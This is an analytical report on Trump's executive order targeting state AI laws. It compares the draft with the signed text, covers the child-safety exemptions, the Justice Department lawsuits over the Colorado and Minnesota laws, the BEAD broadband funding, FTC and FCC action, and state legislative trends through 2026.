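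The White House asked several Republican governors for feedback on an order that Trump could sign, according to sources in Axios' *MAGA scrambles to influence Trump's AI executive order*. The sources would not identify the governors. Sanders had opposed the effort in November, but her spokesman now said she looked forward to working with the administration to win the race against China "and also protect Americans". DeSantis's office did not respond.

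Conservatives also sent the White House two rival drafts that week, written with some input from right-wing groups concerned with AI and the family. One would have made "human flourishing" the main aim of national AI policy and defined the term as improvements in national security, middle-class prosperity, family health and human well-being. It would also have set up a working group on AI in which the National Governors Association and other state and local bodies shared the chair with the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The other still opposed state laws, but only "woke state AI laws", meaning those that allegedly discriminate by race, sex or another protected characteristic.

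Wes Hodges of the Heritage Foundation approved of both, calling the first "a legitimate effort" and the second appropriately targeted. He thought it "extreme" to strike down every state AI law because of "a few bad apples".

Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) called the rival drafts a "failed last-minute bid". That description fits the first draft, since the signed order has no working group and does not mention human flourishing. The second may have had a little influence, since the signed order singles out only Colorado's law, the obvious target for anyone worried about "woke" AI. But Sacks already disliked that law, so the resemblance doesn't show that the draft influenced the order.

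### The two texts compared

*President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions*, a note by the law firm Moore & Van Allen, describes the draft as similar to the signed order in overall substance but "more combative" in tone. The official text of the signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), largely supports this.

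| Section | Draft order | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy | Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence |
| 1, purpose | Attacks California's and Colorado's laws; complains of "DEI" and regulatory capture | Attacks only Colorado's law; complains of "ideological bias"; promises to work with Congress |
| 2, policy | "Minimally burdensome, uniform" framework | "Minimally burdensome" framework |
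| 3, task force | Challenges state AI laws | Challenges state AI laws "inconsistent with" section 2 |
| 4, Commerce's list | Laws that conflict with section 1 | "Onerous" laws that conflict with section 2; may also list laws that promote innovation |
| 5(a), BEAD | States with listed laws lose non-deployment funds | States with "onerous" listed laws lose them |
| 5(b), other grants | No role for Sacks; states promise not to enforce laws in any year they take the money | Agencies consult Sacks; the promise covers the grant's "performance period" |
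| 6 and 7, FCC and FTC | Disclosure proceeding and policy statement | No change of substance |
| 8(a), bill for Congress | Sacks and the legislative director | Sacks and Kratsios |
| 8(b), exemptions | None | Child safety, data centres, state procurement and use of AI, "other topics" |

Most of the cuts were in section 1, which contains no instructions. The signed order no longer mentions California, the 1,000 bills or the "sophisticated proponents" of regulatory capture. It also drops the term "DEI" but applies the complaint behind it more widely. The draft accused only Colorado of forcing companies to build ideological bias into their models, whereas the signed order says that state laws in general are "increasingly responsible" for this. The passage on Colorado still leaves out the word "unlawful" when it quotes the law's definition of discrimination.

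The new material in section 1 addresses some of the critics' objections. It calls for a national framework that protects children, prevents censorship, respects copyrights and safeguards communities. It also describes the action against states as a stopgap "until such a national standard exists", though the order sets no end date for the lawsuits or the funding cuts.

DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) calls the copyright promise notable because Trump had said in July that AI companies should not have to pay for using articles and books. The promise may have been meant for Republicans such as Blackburn, who had fought the moratorium partly to protect Tennessee's music industry. However, copyright is not among the exemptions in section 8(b).

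The signed order omits "uniform" from section 2 but keeps it in section 8(a), under which Sacks and Kratsios must recommend a "uniform Federal policy framework". DLA Piper and Axios both quoted the draft's version of section 2 as if Trump had signed it.

A few edits could matter in practice. Under the draft, Commerce would have measured state laws against section 1, which condemned California's new disclosure law, SB 53. Under the signed order, it measures them against section 2, a single sentence about keeping rules minimally burdensome. That removes the most direct route to listing SB 53, but Commerce must still identify laws whose disclosure rules may violate the First Amendment, and these could still include SB 53. The new limit on the task force is also weak, because a lawyer could describe almost any regulation as more than minimally burdensome.

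The word "onerous" has a clearer purpose in the BEAD clause. Commerce may now also list state laws it likes, and without "onerous" a state could have lost its broadband money for passing one of them. Neither text defines the word. The change to the grant conditions could even make them stricter, because a grant's performance period can last several years.

Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) links to the signed order on the White House website, at an address that still contains the words "eliminating state law obstruction" from the draft's title. Someone had probably prepared the page under that title, which would suggest a late change.

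### What the exemptions cover

Section 8(b) is the main addition, and several summaries misdescribed it. Under it, the "legislative recommendation" from Sacks and Kratsios "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws" on child safety, data centres and computing infrastructure, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. It leaves room for general reforms to data-centre permits and for "other topics as shall be determined", but does not specify who will determine them.

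This restricts only what two White House advisers may propose to Congress, not the task force, Commerce's list, the BEAD notice, the grant conditions or the two commissions. Hayes, Schenck and colleagues (2025), in *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States*, were therefore wrong to tell clients that state laws on children and government use of AI "will not be invalidated". The order could not invalidate any law by itself, and it does not stop the Justice Department from asking a court to strike down a child-safety law.

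Mintz (2025) was more careful but still wrote that the order "suggests" states will keep their authority in these areas. Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, called section 8(b) a "carve-out" for state child-safety laws but then quoted it accurately. Broadband Breakfast's *Summary of Differences Between Draft and Final AI Executive Order* wrongly claimed that the draft already contained exemptions and the final version only refined them. It also left out Sacks's new role in the grants clause.

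Morrison Foerster correctly described the exemptions as limits on the "call for legislation", as did Arroyo in a summary for the legal site Lawfare. In the National Education Policy Center's *Tomorrow's Mess*, Casey Mock, the critic who accused Sacks of misleading Republican governors about the exemption, named New York's SAFE for Kids Act and Nebraska's Kids Code among the laws that Sacks could still threaten.

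If Florida passed the parental controls DeSantis wanted for AI, Sacks and Kratsios could not recommend that Congress override them as long as they were "otherwise lawful". But Commerce could still list the law as onerous and make Florida ineligible for its non-deployment funds. Bondi could sue, and other agencies might then ask Florida to promise not to enforce the law in return for a grant. Florida's only protection against these actions would be Sacks's spoken assurance at the signing that the administration was "not pushing back" on child safety.

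Gibson Dunn attributed the exemptions to "intense pressure" from Republican-controlled states such as Florida. This is plausible given the White House's calls to governors and how closely the exemptions match their complaints. If so, the governors won a real concession about a future bill, but the White House gave up little by making it. Congress had already refused twice that year to override state AI laws, and it would not have to follow the advisers' recommendation if it tried again. The provisions that could hurt a state without any new law were almost unchanged, and Sacks had a say in one more of them.

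California also benefited, because the signed order no longer singled out its law, SB 53, for attack. On the day of the signing, Hochul sent New York's RAISE Act back to legislators with changes that would make it almost identical to SB 53. DLA Piper found the timing notable and suggested that the range of acceptable state AI laws might be narrowing.

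## Whether the order could do what it threatened

The signed order set four fixed deadlines. The Justice Department set up its task force on time, but the other three tasks, all due on 11 March 2026, were late.

| Task | Who had to act | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | Justice Department | 10 January 2026 | Set up on 9 January |
| List of onerous state laws | Commerce Department | 11 March 2026 | Still unpublished in late April |
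| Notice on BEAD money | NTIA | 11 March 2026 | Still missing on 30 September |
| Statement on "truthful outputs" | Federal Trade Commission | 11 March 2026 | Proposed version on 1 July |
| Disclosure proceeding | Federal Communications Commission | 90 days after the list | No deadline until the list appears |
| Recommendation to Congress | Sacks and Kratsios | None | Three-page framework on 20 March |

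### The lawsuits

Andreessen Horowitz set out the best-known legal theory against state AI laws in September 2025. The firm relies on *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 Supreme Court case. Under *Pike*, a state law that treats local and outside businesses alike can still violate the dormant commerce clause if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The firm argues that bills such as New York's RAISE Act are unlikely to produce the large safety benefits promised. If the benefits are close to zero, even a moderate burden on interstate commerce can look excessive.

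Bullock thought this argument had no merit against the laws the draft named. He relied on *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farmers were in other states. As Bullock reads Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion, a state law is generally safe unless it deliberately favours local businesses over out-of-state ones. Even those who make the commerce clause argument usually concede that the state AI laws don't do that. Bullock also doubted that a federal court would overrule New York's legislature on whether the RAISE Act would make New Yorkers safer, which is a policy judgement.

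Bullock also thought *Pike* was a poor fit. Arizona had required growers to pack their cantaloupes in the state, mainly to protect the reputation of its fruit, and the Court noted that the requirement was not a safety law. *Ross* did not overrule *Pike*, so the theory is still available. Bullock accepted that the task force might use it successfully against some other state law, such as one that burdened out-of-state developers and exempted local ones. But SB 53 would be a strange target, since many of the companies it regulates are Californian.

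The order's second ground was that existing federal regulations preempt some state laws. Few federal AI regulations existed for a state law to conflict with. Bullock expected the task force to have "slim pickings" and pointed out that any company facing a plausible conflict could sue without the Justice Department's help.

That left laws that were "otherwise unlawful". The law firm Manatt, in *The Coming AI Preemption War*, expected the department to challenge these under the First Amendment, arguing that a model's output is expressive speech, so a state that requires developers to prevent discriminatory output is dictating what they say. Manatt considered the administration's constitutional theories powerful in the abstract but fragile or untested in practice.

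The Department of Justice memo that created the task force, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), repeats the three grounds from the order and names no state law. The Attorney General or her designee chairs the task force, and its members come from existing offices, including the Solicitor General's office, which argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court.

The department's first case came 15 weeks later, when it joined a suit that a company had started. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued on 9 April over the Colorado AI Act, which was due to take effect on 30 June. xAI argued that the Act violated the US Constitution and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the Act during the case. The Justice Department joined on 24 April, apparently its first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order was signed, according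 to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*.

Harmeet Dhillon, an assistant attorney general, said Colorado was coercing companies into products that advance a "radical, far left worldview at odds with the Constitution", according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reported that the department's complaint did not mention the Act's effects on other states. The department therefore did not use the commerce clause argument, which was the first ground listed in the order and the centre of Sacks's case. Its lawyers probably did not think this was their best argument, at least against this law. The department's press statement did not mention the task force, though Jenner & Block thought the intervention could well have resulted from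 the order.

On 14 May Colorado replaced the Act with a much narrower law, before any court ruled. The administration could reasonably call this a success, because the state law it disliked most never took effect. It is hard to say how much the lawsuit contributed. Polis had wanted to be rid of the Act since the day he signed it, Weiser agreed that it needed work, and efforts to amend it were under way before xAI sued. Proskauer thought the suit reflected a growing worry that those efforts would fail. The federal intervention may have made legislators act faster, but it produced no precedent the department could use against another state.

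The department also took part in a case about Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", which took effect on 1 August. The law prohibits website operators and software developers from letting users create realistic images that expose an identifiable person's intimate parts. Violations carry penalties of up to $500,000, and xAI says a company could be liable even if it did not know what a user had made. xAI sued in July on free speech grounds, and the Justice Department filed a statement on 18 August. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) described the filing as support for the company. The department took no position on the injunction xAI wanted, but it argued that Minnesota's law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

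A district judge refused the injunction in September, finding that xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. The federal appeals court in St Louis disagreed and put the law on hold on 2 October, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The hold is temporary, and xAI's lawyers did more to win it than the Justice Department did.

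The filing is still awkward for Sacks, who had promised to leave child-safety laws alone. Minnesota said it passed the law to combat child sexual abuse material made with products like xAI's Grok Imagine. The law also protects adults, and xAI says its tool already has rigorous safeguards. But critics had warned that the order's exemption for child safety would not restrain the Justice Department, and it did not prevent this filing.

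In November 2026 the Justice Department announced another AI task force, this one to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to Dille (2026), *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

### The broadband money

Bullock thought the funding section had more potential to affect state AI laws than any other part of the draft. A state that loses a grant has to bring the lawsuit itself, and may wait years for the money even if it wins.

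In such a suit, a state could use the same three arguments that had just succeeded in Rhode Island. The Transportation Department had required states to help enforce federal immigration law as a condition of their transport grants. In early November 2025 a federal district court there ruled that the conditions were unlawful because:

- the laws that created the grants did not authorise them;
- they were "arbitrary and capricious", which the Administrative Procedure Act forbids;
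- they violated the Constitution's Spending Clause, which limits the conditions that Washington can attach to its money.

Bullock found each argument at least somewhat plausible for BEAD. The statute does not appear to let the government withhold broadband money for reasons largely unrelated to broadband. Taking back approved funds to serve a goal Congress never set is arguably arbitrary, and the threat is arguably coercive. But he declined to predict the result. The two cases differ in ways that could help or hurt the states, and higher courts could still reverse the Rhode Island ruling.

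The argument about statutory authority looks strongest. Both versions of the order direct Commerce to withhold money only where federal law allows it, so the instruction has no effect if the BEAD statute doesn't allow such a condition. Republicans in Congress had also tried that summer to tie BEAD money to state AI laws by statute, which would have been less necessary if Commerce already had the power. Courts usually give little weight to failed bills, though, so this would be a supporting point at best.

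The threat to other discretionary grants is harder to assess. Bullock expected the answer to vary by programme, because a condition about AI laws is more closely related to the purpose of some grants than others.

No state could test these arguments on BEAD until NTIA said which states were ineligible. NTIA's guidance was supposed to cover how states could spend the remaining $21 billion and which states might be barred from it. Five days before the March deadline, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, postponed the guidance to review comments and hear from state broadband officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported that Roth told a House subcommittee in June that the guidance would come "this summer".

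On 3 September NTIA published narrower guidance, which told states to spend part of the leftover money on a new round of network construction for homes and businesses that last year's bidding had missed. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) noted that the rest of the guidance, including the part on "onerous" AI laws, was still to come.

An NTIA spokesperson said the agency would address other uses once it knew roughly how much the new round would cost. States have up to 97 days to settle which locations qualify and 90 more for bidding. NTIA then has 90 days to approve the plans. On that timetable, states could still have been disputing which addresses qualify in early December 2026, and the last approvals might not come until June 2027.

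The new round could also reduce the amount of money at risk under the order. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) reports an estimate by Michael Santorelli of New York Law School that reaching up to a million additional locations would cost between $5.6 billion and $9.3 billion. That would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion. More would remain if there are only about 477,000 locations, the figure in an NTIA slide deck.

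NTIA's stated reasons for the delay concern public comments and construction, not AI. But the delay withholds the money from every state, whether or not it regulates AI, and Republicans have complained too. At the end of September, Republican Senators Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana joined four colleagues in demanding the guidance, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). Senator Deb Fischer of Nebraska wants leftover money for precision farming, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). If Commerce eventually cuts off a state, it will do so after senators from both parties have spent months asking for the money.

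Meanwhile, by late August NTIA had approved every state's final plan for its main construction grant, including California's. California and Illinois were still waiting for a second approval from another Commerce agency.

### The two commissions

The Communications Act lets the FCC override some state rules on "telecommunications services" and "information services", but Bullock found that AI systems fit neither category under existing precedents. He quotes Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, who called the attempt to extend the Act to AI "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

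Under President Joe Biden, a Commerce Department bureau tried to use the Defense Production Act to impose reporting rules on AI developers, but Bullock knew of no similar power that would let the FCC do the same. He suggested a more modest reading, in which the FCC and Sacks would design a disclosure standard for Congress to enact. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, had said he was "taking a look" at the agency's powers.

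The FCC's deadline depends on Commerce's list of state laws. Jenner & Block, writing after the Justice Department joined the Colorado case on 24 April, found that Commerce had still not published the list, although some web pages date its release to March.

The FTC proposed a statement on 1 July, nearly four months late, based on the theory that a company can't obey some state laws without deceiving its customers. The proposal mentions Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) points out that the state had replaced that ban seven weeks earlier.

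A final version of the policy statement would not cancel any state law, because such statements generally can't preempt one by themselves. But companies could cite it in court, and the FTC could build on it later. A judge might also notice that the agency has read the same statute very differently. Under its previous chair, Lina Khan, the FTC published guidance suggesting that selling a racially biased algorithm could be an unfair or deceptive practice. Under the new theory, a company risks breaking the same law if it alters a model's answers to remove bias.

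### Whether the threat deterred states

The order could have succeeded without winning in court if state legislators had stopped passing AI laws. Bullock thought some states might stop rather than risk their grants. He quoted Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who had argued during the moratorium fight that small conservative states with large rural populations need the BEAD money, while California and New York can manage without it. If they were right, the order would mostly have deterred legislators in the president's own party.

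ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were "increasingly" regulating AI. The best count, from Brennen (2026) in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, is less clear.

| By 1 July | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI laws enacted | 121 | 109 |
| States that had enacted one | 39 | 29 |
| AI laws per enacting state | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Data centre laws enacted | 27 | 28 |

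Total output fell by only a tenth, but the number of states involved fell by a quarter. One might expect this if the order had deterred the more hesitant states but not the committed ones.

Much of the drop has simpler explanations, however. Ten of the 21 states without a new AI law were still in session, and observers widely expected California to pass one. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, which could account for up to four of the ten missing states. Some states may also have felt less need for a new law after passing one in 2025. Republicans in Congress were still pursuing preemption of their own, so the order was not the only federal threat.

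The states that held back don't fit the prediction either. Sixty-one per cent of states under full Republican control had enacted an AI law, against 69 per cent of those under full Democratic control, a small gap for groups of this size. States without a new law did have more BEAD money on average, $921 million against $742 million, but Brennen calculated that this difference would reverse once California passed a law. The count can't isolate the order's effect because it compares only two years and has no group of states that the order didn't affect.

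The order may have had more influence on what states chose to regulate. Fourteen states, eight under Republican control and six under Democratic control, passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products. Most of these laws require warnings that the chatbot is not human and address risks such as self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Brennen suggested that the order's exemptions for child safety and data centres may have reduced its chilling effect in those areas, though he thought both would have attracted attention anyway. The exemptions gave state laws little protection, but legislators could still have found them reassuring.

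Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, the order's main target, suffered what Brennen called a "near total collapse". Colorado's retreat was the clearest example.

States made more progress in regulating frontier AI than the administration might have hoped. Illinois legislators passed a safety bill that goes beyond SB 53 by requiring yearly outside audits, and Connecticut adopted protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers. No other state was close to passing a full frontier law by July. By then, the administration had restricted or delayed the release of some advanced models on national security grounds. These decisions make it harder to defend the draft order's claim that California's worries about catastrophic risk were "purely speculative".

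### What Congress might do instead

The White House sent Congress its framework for AI legislation on 20 March. It was three pages long and offered only "rough guidance", according to a Broadband Breakfast summary carried by the news aggregator longform.social. A bill would have to settle the questions the order left open, most importantly which state rules a national standard would replace. A separate order on testing AI models, which Trump postponed in May, would not have settled that question either.

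The FRONTIER Act, a 2026 federal bill, uses "floor preemption", which usually means that federal law sets a minimum and overrides only weaker state rules, so states can still require more. California could then keep any part of SB 53 that was stricter than the federal standard. This is more generous to the states than what Weiser had said he would accept, but it would do little about the patchwork that Sacks and Andreessen complained of, because companies could still face different rules in every state that went beyond the minimum.

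Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms and will take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state AI laws to survive but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. A bill that removes state laws without replacing them, as the moratorium would have done, now has little chance. A national standard is more plausible, but Trump would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto, and most Democrats have opposed the kind of preemption he wants.
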